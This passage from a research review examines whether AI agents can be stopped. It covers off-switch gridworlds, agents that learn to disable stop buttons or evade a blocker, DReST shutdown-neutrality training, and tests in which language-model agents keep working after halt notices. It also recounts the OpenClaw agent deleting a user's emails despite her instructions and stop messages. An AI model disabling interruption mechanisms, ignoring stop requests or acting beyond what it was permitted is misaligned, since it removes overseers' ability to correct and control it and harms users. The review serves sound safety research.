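A designer can instead reward the gate for blocking on a signal and penalise it for blocking without one. This gate stops the agent whatever p is. But each stop loses the go policy 100 points, and if the go policy is still learning from the task reward, it may learn to get around the gate. The *Road Runner* agent in Saunders and colleagues' experiments did this when it found a corner where the blocker failed to detect the danger. Freezing the go policy prevents this, but the agent can then no longer adapt to its task. Adding the gate's objective to the task reward doesn't resolve the conflict, because a small reward for stopping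 won't outweigh 100 points for finishing.

### The off-switch environment

Leike and colleagues built a gridworld to test whether an agent would interfere with its own off switch. The agent has to cross a warehouse to a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point per step. The direct route goes through a narrow corridor with an interruption cell. An agent that enters this cell has a 50 per cent chance of being stuck there until the episode ends at step 100. A button elsewhere disables the interruption, but reaching it lengthens the route.

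Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour to press the button takes 12. The direct route earns 42 points without an interruption and −100 with one, which averages −29 if interruptions happen half the time. The detour always earns 38, and it would still be the better choice if interruptions happened only 3 per cent of the time.

The hidden performance score counts only uninterrupted episodes, so the direct route scores higher. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) explain in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* that they always want the agent to risk the interruption.

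Of the two deep reinforcement-learning agents tested, A2C, an on-policy actor-critic method, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, an off-policy extension of deep Q-learning, went straight for the goal. Their plotted scores differed by only 4 points, so a tester who looked only at the scores could easily miss the difference in behavior.

Rainbow's good behaviour also depended on two technical choices. When the agent tries to move left in the interruption cell, the interruption replaces this with a move up, into a wall. Leike and colleagues had to change the program so that Rainbow learned from the move up. They also had Rainbow learn from one step at a time, because its usual updates over several steps are partly on-policy.

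Each agent trained for a million steps in 20 runs, and the researchers dropped the worst quarter of the runs. The results agree with Orseau and Armstrong's theory about on-policy and off-policy learning. However, A2C and Rainbow differ in many other ways, and a version of Rainbow with Sarsa's update would have been a cleaner comparison. The environment also tests only whether an agent interferes with a stop, not whether it obeys one, because the interruption cell held the agent in place.

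### Penalties and rewards for being stopped

Like RIFT, some older methods use interventions as a penalty. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trained simulated and physical robots without a task reward. A person or a simulated expert takes over when the robot behaves badly. The step before the intervention receives a reward of −1, and every other step receives 0. An off-policy algorithm based on soft actor-critic then learns to make interventions as rare as possible.

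Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitated the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, whereas one that learned to avoid interventions would stay out of such situations. In their simulated tasks, learning to avoid interventions worked two to three times better on average than the best variants of DAgger, which imitates the expert's corrections.

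This works if the expert is more likely to intervene when the robot acts badly, as Luo and colleagues assume. The off-switch environment breaks that assumption because its interruptions are random. With their reward, the corridor would earn an average of −0.5 and the button route 0, so the agent would press the button however long the detour was. Standing still at the start would also earn 0, but the agent would then be over-inhibited, like the walker that froze in front of blocks. A supervisor could discourage the agent from pressing the button by intervening whenever the agent approached it, but only while watching.

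Rewarding the agent for being stopped can create the opposite problem, giving it a reason to cause the signal. In the break-even example, an agent about to finish is indifferent to the signal only if stopping earns exactly 100 points. It gains by preventing the signal if stopping earns less, and by causing it if stopping earns more. The break-even amount also changes during the task. An agent 100 steps from finishing values the finish at 37 points, so a fixed reward of 100 would give it a strong reason to get stopped at once.

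*Enter the Matrix* rejects this kind of compensation because the designer would have to calculate the right amount and assign it to the right states. A proposal called utility indifference adds a correction that varies with the situation, so that shutting down is always worth as much as continuing. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) objects that such an agent would act as if shutdown were impossible and would have no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely.

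*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an extreme case from earlier work by Martin and colleagues. If every state has a negative reward except shutdown, which has a reward of zero, an optimal agent shuts down as soon as it can. Some researchers have proposed giving an agent the goal of shutting down and making useful work the means of achieving it. Thornley and colleagues reply that the agent might misbehave on purpose to get shut down, or try to prevent anyone from turning it back on.

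*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) summarises an argument that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown if the designer never considers stopping. Many models represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself, so an agent that enters it can't reach any other. If an agent could reach shutdown or any of nine other permanent states, and the designer assigned their rewards at random, shutdown would be the best choice only one time in ten.

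Designers don't assign rewards at random, though. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, criticises a related theorem about trained agents, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that works well in training, however oddly that function treats new situations. He argues that leading AI systems apply what they have learned to new situations much more reliably than this, so an agent that has obeyed shutdown requests before may obey a new one. His argument is less persuasive for a lander that has learned only to land, because it has no such experience.

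### Continuing the task in a simulation

In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison let an interrupted agent keep earning reward in a simulation. When a person presses a stop button, the agent's sensor data and commands switch from the real robot to a simulated one, and the person can then move the real robot to safety.

In a gridworld experiment, a Q-learning agent earned 10 points for each step in a particular cell and lost 1 point for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around and pressed a button about 50 times in each 1,000-step trial. Each press moved the agent away from its cell in a random direction. The agent could go to the button and disable it.

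| Training condition | Reward per trial | Did the agent disable the button? |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Interruptions with the simulation | 9,967 | No |
| Simulation, but an immediate return to the real world | 9,758 | No |

The Q-learning agent learned to disable the button, which lost it 22 points, compared with more than 4,300 for leaving the button alone. Orseau and Armstrong's proof doesn't rule this out if the agent records the action it intended instead of the one it was made to take.

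The person may have left the robot far from its work, so Riedl and Harrison run two copies of the agent before ending the simulation. One copy steers the real robot back without learning, while the other continues to learn in the simulation. When the robot reaches a state with the highest reward the agent has received, the program transfers the learned values to the real robot and ends the simulation.

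In another layout, the button was one cell away from its original position and there was no penalty for being outside the rewarding cell. There, the agent that returned immediately learned to disable the button every time, while the agent with the gradual return never did.

With the simulation, the reward is a less accurate measure of the agent's work. In the trial where the agent earned 9,967 points with the simulation, the real robot spent 263 steps away from its cell or travelling back. If those steps had counted at their real value, the total would have been about 7,070.

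The simulation also has to be as rewarding as the real environment. If the task is harder in the simulation, the agent may learn to avoid interruptions, and if it is easier, the agent may learn to seek them. Riedl and Harrison haven't proved that their method works in every environment, and they don't guarantee that it works for an agent that can inspect or change the code connecting it to its sensors. The method therefore suits a simple robot better than an agent that writes software.

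### Making an agent neutral about how long it runs

Thornley and colleagues instead train the agent to have no preference about when it shuts down, while still preferring to do well in whatever time it has. In their terms, an agent prefers one run to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

The training uses a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays the same gridworld many times in a row, and in each run it can press a button that delays shutdown. In run i, collecting a coin of value c earns

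λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, so the reward shrinks when the agent repeats a length too often.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and each run can be long or short. In the first four runs, the agent chose long three times and short once. In the fifth, collecting everything earns 0.9 if the run is long and 1.11 if it is short. The agent would earn more by alternating lengths, but it can't do so because it can't tell which run it is in. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that maximises this reward chooses between the lengths at random, with equal probabilities, and collects as much as possible in the time available.

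They use two measures to test how close an agent comes:

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (expected coins in runs of length l) / (most possible in runs of length l)

P(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length l. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is 1 if the agent always collects as much as its chosen length allows.

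In the main gridworld, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. The researchers trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward. The ordinary agents almost always pressed the button, and scored 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, and scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. They also learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

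A designer may not know m for a real task, so the researchers removed it from the formula and made one run length up to ten times as rewarding as the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5, but an agent with a neutrality of 0.5 still chooses one length 89 per cent of the time.

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent trained to choose at random between running times won't necessarily resist shutdown half the time in use. Outside training, they say, an agent rarely chooses its running time directly. It chooses between gambles, such as accepting a 60 per cent chance of early shutdown or giving something up to lower that chance to 30 per cent. An agent with no preference between two running times should be unwilling to give anything up to change the odds, just as a person who is happy to decide by tossing a coin wouldn't pay to bias it. The argument needs further assumptions, including that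 the agent always has to give something up to resist shutdown.

### Results with larger agents

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026) applied DReST to neural networks using two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested the networks in gridworlds they had not seen in training.

| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
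| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The ordinary agents were more useful than the DReST agents in the gridworlds they had trained on, but less useful in new ones. The researchers suspect that acting partly at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting.

They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on multiple-choice questions about imaginary tasks. Neutrality on new tasks rose from 0.01 to almost 1 for Qwen and from 0.71 to almost 1 for Llama.

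A harder test measured whether the models would accept lower scores to change the odds of an early shutdown. In one question, a model drafting a speech has a 60 per cent chance of an early shutdown with a score of 4, and a 40 per cent chance of a later one with a score of 9. It can change the chances to 30 and 70 per cent, but this lowers each score by 1. The expected score rises from 6.0 to 6.5, so a model that maximised its expected score would make the change. A neutral model would not, because its score would be lower whichever shutdown time occurred.

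On 500 such questions, the average probability of paying fell from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama. After training, paying was almost never the most likely answer, but if the models sampled their answers from these probabilities, they would still pay about a quarter of the time.

Llama also overgeneralised, becoming reluctant to affect its shutdown time even when doing so would have improved its score at every length. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model was told explicitly that it could influence a human overseer, and DReST reduced how often it did so from 91 to 47 per cent. These results show that the training can carry over to a new kind of question, but they provide little evidence about what an agent would do during a long task in which nobody presented the choice as a list of options.

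### How much performance does neutrality cost?

Thorstad argues that the usefulness measure hides a large loss of performance. The measure compares an agent only with others that run for the same length of time, so a short run with few coins can score as highly as a long run with many. In the main gridworld, an agent that always pressed the button would collect coins worth 3 points, while a perfectly neutral one would average 2.5.

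Thorstad points out that the loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable, because a neutral agent still chooses the short run half the time. As a share of the total, the loss can't exceed half when there are only two lengths, but with ten lengths and almost all the reward in the longest, a neutral agent could lose nearly 90 per cent.

Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax, and doubts that the evidence for dangerous resistance to shutdown is strong enough to justify paying it.

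The DReST researchers don't appear to have replied to him directly, but *Towards Shutdownable Agents* addresses part of the criticism. It acknowledges that total coins would be closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness. The researchers rejected that measure because a high score would require the agent to prefer longer runs, a preference they want to remove. They cite a theoretical argument that neutral agents can still be useful in the everyday sense, and plan to test it.

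The loss also arises only when an agent can affect how long it runs. A robot that works a fixed shift would lose nothing by being neutral about its length, but an agent that often needs to ask for more time could lose a great deal.

The researchers themselves raise another concern, that neutrality may be as hard to train reliably as good goals. If so, it would be a poor safeguard against bad goals. They expect neutrality to be easier to train because the length of a run is simple to observe and reward, but they haven't yet compared it with other training targets.

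### Neutrality is not obedience

Thorstad distinguishes shutting down on request from not trying to prevent the request. DReST is designed for not trying to prevent it. The original gridworld agents observed only their own position, the coins and the shutdown-delay button, so they had no stop signal to obey. The program ended each run when time was up. Riedl and Harrison's agent also has no stop signal to obey, and it carries on with its task in the simulation while a person controls the robot.

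An agent that is neutral about how long it runs may still try to avoid a pause. If a person holds a DReST agent still for two steps of a four-step run, the length of the run doesn't change, but the agent may no longer be able to reach the best coin. DReST deliberately trains preferences between runs of the same length, so the agent would have a reason to avoid the pause. The same applies to an order to take a slower route.

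Thorstad suggests that a request can change what the agent should do. His dog prefers to eat unpleasant things it finds on walks, but drops them when he tells it to. Similarly, an agent could prefer to continue in general but to stop once someone asks. The request is evidence that continuing may do harm, so it raises p in the break-even calculation.

This depends on how well the person judges the danger. Suppose that continuing is harmful in 10 per cent of episodes, and that the person asks the agent to stop in 90 per cent of those. If the person also asks it to stop in 2 per cent of the harmless episodes, a request means an 83 per cent chance of harm, and the agent obeys. If the person asks in 10 per cent of the harmless episodes, the chance is only 50 per cent, and the agent ignores the request. An agent that treats requests purely as evidence will therefore disobey a cautious person.

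The agent's reward also has to include the harm the person is worried about. Thornley and colleagues make a similar objection to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent is uncertain about its goal and learns it from human behaviour. They argue that the agent must already aim to satisfy the person's preferences, and that giving it this aim is the larger unsolved problem. If the reward doesn't include the person's reason for stopping the agent, p remains zero however clearly the agent recognises the request. The designer then has to reward obedience directly or use a gate that the agent can't influence.

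## Do language-model agents stop when told to?

Most of the capable agents of 2026 are language models, neural networks that first learn to continue text and then train on tasks such as using websites. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers of web agents have turned to reinforcement learning for this second stage. A program called a harness gives the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes, and adds the results to the text it reads next.

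A person who wants a language-model agent to stop usually sends it a message, which the network receives as more text alongside the task and everything the agent has read so far. This is the single-network baseline on a much larger scale, because the stop signal is one more input and no inhibitory module responds to it. Unlike the lander, a language model has already learned what "stop" means. If that were enough to make it stop, a clear command would work without any added mechanism.

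### A halt notice in the middle of a task

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested halt notices that come from the resource an agent is using, such as a server. Each notice starts with a fixed code, followed by a plain-English request to issue no more commands, report what has happened so far and return control to the operator. Under the accompanying rules, an unfinished task is no reason to continue, but the agent may take the smallest step needed to leave things in a safe state.

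The first agents used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models. They had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs. After the first or second command, the harness added the notice to the command's output in 20 trials and inserted it as a message in the conversation in another 20. No agent stopped in any of the 40 trials. On average they ran about 2.5 more commands, roughly the rest of the check.

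The position of the request did affect whether the agents noticed it. Their final reports mentioned it in all 20 trials when it was in the conversation, and in none when it was in the command output. But the agents that noticed the request still finished the task, and often mentioned the request only afterwards, so a more prominent signal would have fixed only part of the problem.

Agents also have good reason to distrust orders in tool output. Attackers can hide instructions in web pages and files (prompt injection), and an agent that obeyed them all would be easy to hijack. The trials with the notice in the conversation are therefore better evidence of disobedience. Even in those trials, the remaining commands only read information. Munirathinam acknowledges that finishing a short, harmless check is different from defying an order, although both count as failures.

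Other models behaved differently. The table compares the halt notice in command output with a notice that the agents received when they connected to the server, before starting a task. That earlier notice prohibited access by automated agents.

| Model | Withdrew before starting | Stopped during the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

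Munirathinam concludes that requests to stop are less effective once an agent has started. The results for the two OpenAI models fit that conclusion: like people, they withhold an action more reliably than they cancel one. Gemini shows the opposite pattern. The two tests used different tasks and wording, so neither pattern is firm evidence about the effect of timing alone.

In 176 trials with milder notices, which asked the agents to slow down or only warned them, no agent withdrew. The agents therefore weren't reacting only to the code at the start of the notice.

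Munirathinam then added an interceptor to the harness that scanned every tool result for the halt code and ended the run before the model could act again. On a simulated task with six models, it stopped all 120 runs that contained a halt notice and never triggered in 60 runs without one. Without the interceptor, the same models stopped in 28 of 120 runs and took a total of 195 further actions after the notice. Gemini accounted for 20 of these stops. The other five models, including the more recent Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in only 8 of their 100 runs.

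The interceptor scored perfectly because it is designed to end every run in which it detects the code. But an attacker who put the code into a tool result would also trigger it, so a real system would need to check who sent the command.

### Changing the request partway through

A person may want to redirect an agent instead of halting it. Zou and colleagues built InterruptBench from 165 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a forum and a map service. In each task, the user sends another message after the agent has completed about 60 per cent of the steps it took when given only the original request. The message may add a requirement, correct a mistake or retract a detail. Even after a retraction, the agent still has a task to finish, so the benchmark doesn't test whether agents stop completely when told to.

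In one example, an agent is comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changes the starting point. An unsuccessful agent acknowledges the message but leaves the old starting point in the search form, so it gives times for the wrong journey. A successful agent updates the form, recalculates the route and answers.

When the message added a requirement, the agent using Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 of the 165 tasks, or 55 per cent. The weakest of the six models, Mistral Large 3, completed about 22 per cent. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the interruption.

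To measure the benefit of the message, Zou and colleagues ran the same agents without it and scored them on the final request. The Opus agent completed only 22 tasks. With the message, it failed just one of those 22, so interruptions rarely ruined a task that would otherwise have succeeded. However, the agents without the message lacked information they needed. Comparing the interrupted agents with agents given the full request from the start would show how many of the remaining failures came from the interruption and how many from the difficulty of the task.

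The same problem affects the tests with several interruptions. The Opus agent's success rate rose from 5 per cent with no messages to 42 per cent with three, because each message supplied another missing detail. These results show that language models can use new instructions partway through a task, but they don't show that frequent interruptions are harmless.

### Stopping without an outside signal

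*DMAIC-Bench* tests whether an agent can recognise from its own results that it should not continue, without anyone interrupting it. For example, the agent may need to check that a measuring gauge is reliable before analysing the measurements. The benchmark has 97 tasks based on 15 industrial cases. It includes pairs in which the agent reaches the same point but, because the data differ, should continue in one and stop in the other. An agent can't do well on both by always continuing or always stopping.

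Across 13 models, the agents chose correctly in 92 per cent of the paired decisions where they should have continued, but in only 19 per cent of those where they should have stopped or taken another route. Ignorance of the relevant check's result explains only some of the errors. The agents had correctly reported that result in 272 of the decisions where they should not have continued as planned, yet they still chose wrongly in 201 of those.

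The researchers then added two statements to the default instructions: a justified stop counts as completing the task, and invalid work earns no credit. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy at stopping or changing route rose to 79 per cent, but it became worse at continuing when it should. The other 12 models all stayed below 50 per cent at the decisions where they should not have continued.

Explaining the rules for each check, without mentioning permission to stop, also had mixed effects, so a designer can't assume that an instruction that improves one model will improve another. In a smaller test, it raised DeepSeek-v4-pro's accuracy at stopping or changing route by 25 points with almost no loss elsewhere, but it lowered GPT-6 Astra's accuracy at continuing by 42 points.

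The agents' final conclusions were more cautious than their actions. Automatic scoring counts any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. When experts read a sample of the reports, they judged the agents right at 50 per cent of the decisions to stop or change route, compared with 17 per cent under automatic scoring. On that sample, the gap in accuracy between decisions to continue and decisions to stop or change route shrank from 73 points to 25.

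A failed check resembles a hazard that the agent discovers for itself. Permission to stop removes one reason to ignore the hazard, but it isn't a command. An agent could score well on this benchmark and still keep going after a person told it to stop for a reason that wasn't in its data.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer. She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. It began deleting messages anyway. A screenshot that Willison (2026) describes shows her trying to stop it with "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", sent a minute apart.

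According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent lost Yue's original instruction to wait when OpenClaw replaced earlier text with a shorter summary, a process called compaction. OpenClaw did this because a language model can read only a certain amount of text at once, and Yue's inbox exceeded that limit. The same instruction had worked when Yue tested it on a small inbox, and Fortune (2026) reports that she called relying on it a "rookie mistake".

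Her later messages failed for a different reason. Tom's Hardware, citing readers' comments, reports that OpenClaw's built-in stop command was a plain "stop". Yue's messages all contained other words. Version 2026.2.24, released after the incident, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that end a run, and requires the phrase to be the whole message (OpenClaw, 2026). This avoids false stops when a user writes something like "stop sending me this newsletter", but a frightened user may not remember the exact words.

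Yue eventually ran to her computer and ended the processes by hand. It is unclear whether the model received her messages while it was deleting the emails. OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, a later documentation page, describes a default setting that tries to pass new messages to a running agent, and other settings that hold them until the run ends. The accounts don't establish which setting Yue was using, so the case is good evidence that a stop message can fail, but weak evidence that the model read one and chose to continue.

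### Stops outside the model

An international effort to agree on AI safety priorities, centred on a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, involved more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The resulting consensus includes advice to build stop and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, with privileges the agent can't change. It also includes advice to let operators slow, pause, redirect or isolate an agent before they resort to ending its run.

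The studies support this advice for reliability. Gemini often stopped without a dedicated module, so ordinary training can sometimes be enough. But the same request had little or no effect on most of the other models, and a simple gate worked on all of them. None of the three studies added a learned inhibitory module to a language model, so they can't show whether one would make the model itself more reliable.

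An external stop can work even if the model doesn't notice a command or isn't rewarded for obeying it, as long as the agent can't interfere. Some leading models have resisted shutdown in tests. Training such as DReST might weaken an agent's motive to interfere, but the stop mechanism would still need protection.

The stop mechanism also has to reach everything the agent has started. Perez (2026) warns in *The Law of Stop* that a stop at one point may leave activity running elsewhere. For example, ending the main run might not end a job on another computer or a second agent the first one launched. Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and found that about 80 per cent involved no stop. Where a stop had been possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity for one.

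Even a stop that reaches every process can do damage if it comes at the wrong moment. Suppose an agent is moving customer records by deleting them from one database and then writing them to another. If a person ends the run between the two steps, the records will be in neither database. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but Perez points out that the law doesn't define a safe state. A chemical plant may need to shut down in sequence, unlike an escalator, which can stop at once.

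A learned stop could help here because the model may know which steps it has completed. The model could restore the deleted records or finish writing them, then report what it had done. Engineers can provide some of this protection from outside the model, for example by keeping copies and automatically reversing unfinished changes. Those measures wouldn't help once someone has read an email, but the model might be better able to send a correction.

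An agent could treat the rest of its task as necessary for a safe stop. A harness could limit this risk by allowing only a short list of clean-up actions after a stop command and ending the run after a fixed time, even if the agent had not finished. None of the three studies tested that combination. The right time limit would depend on the task, because a minute might be enough to restore a database but far too long to let an agent keep deleting one.
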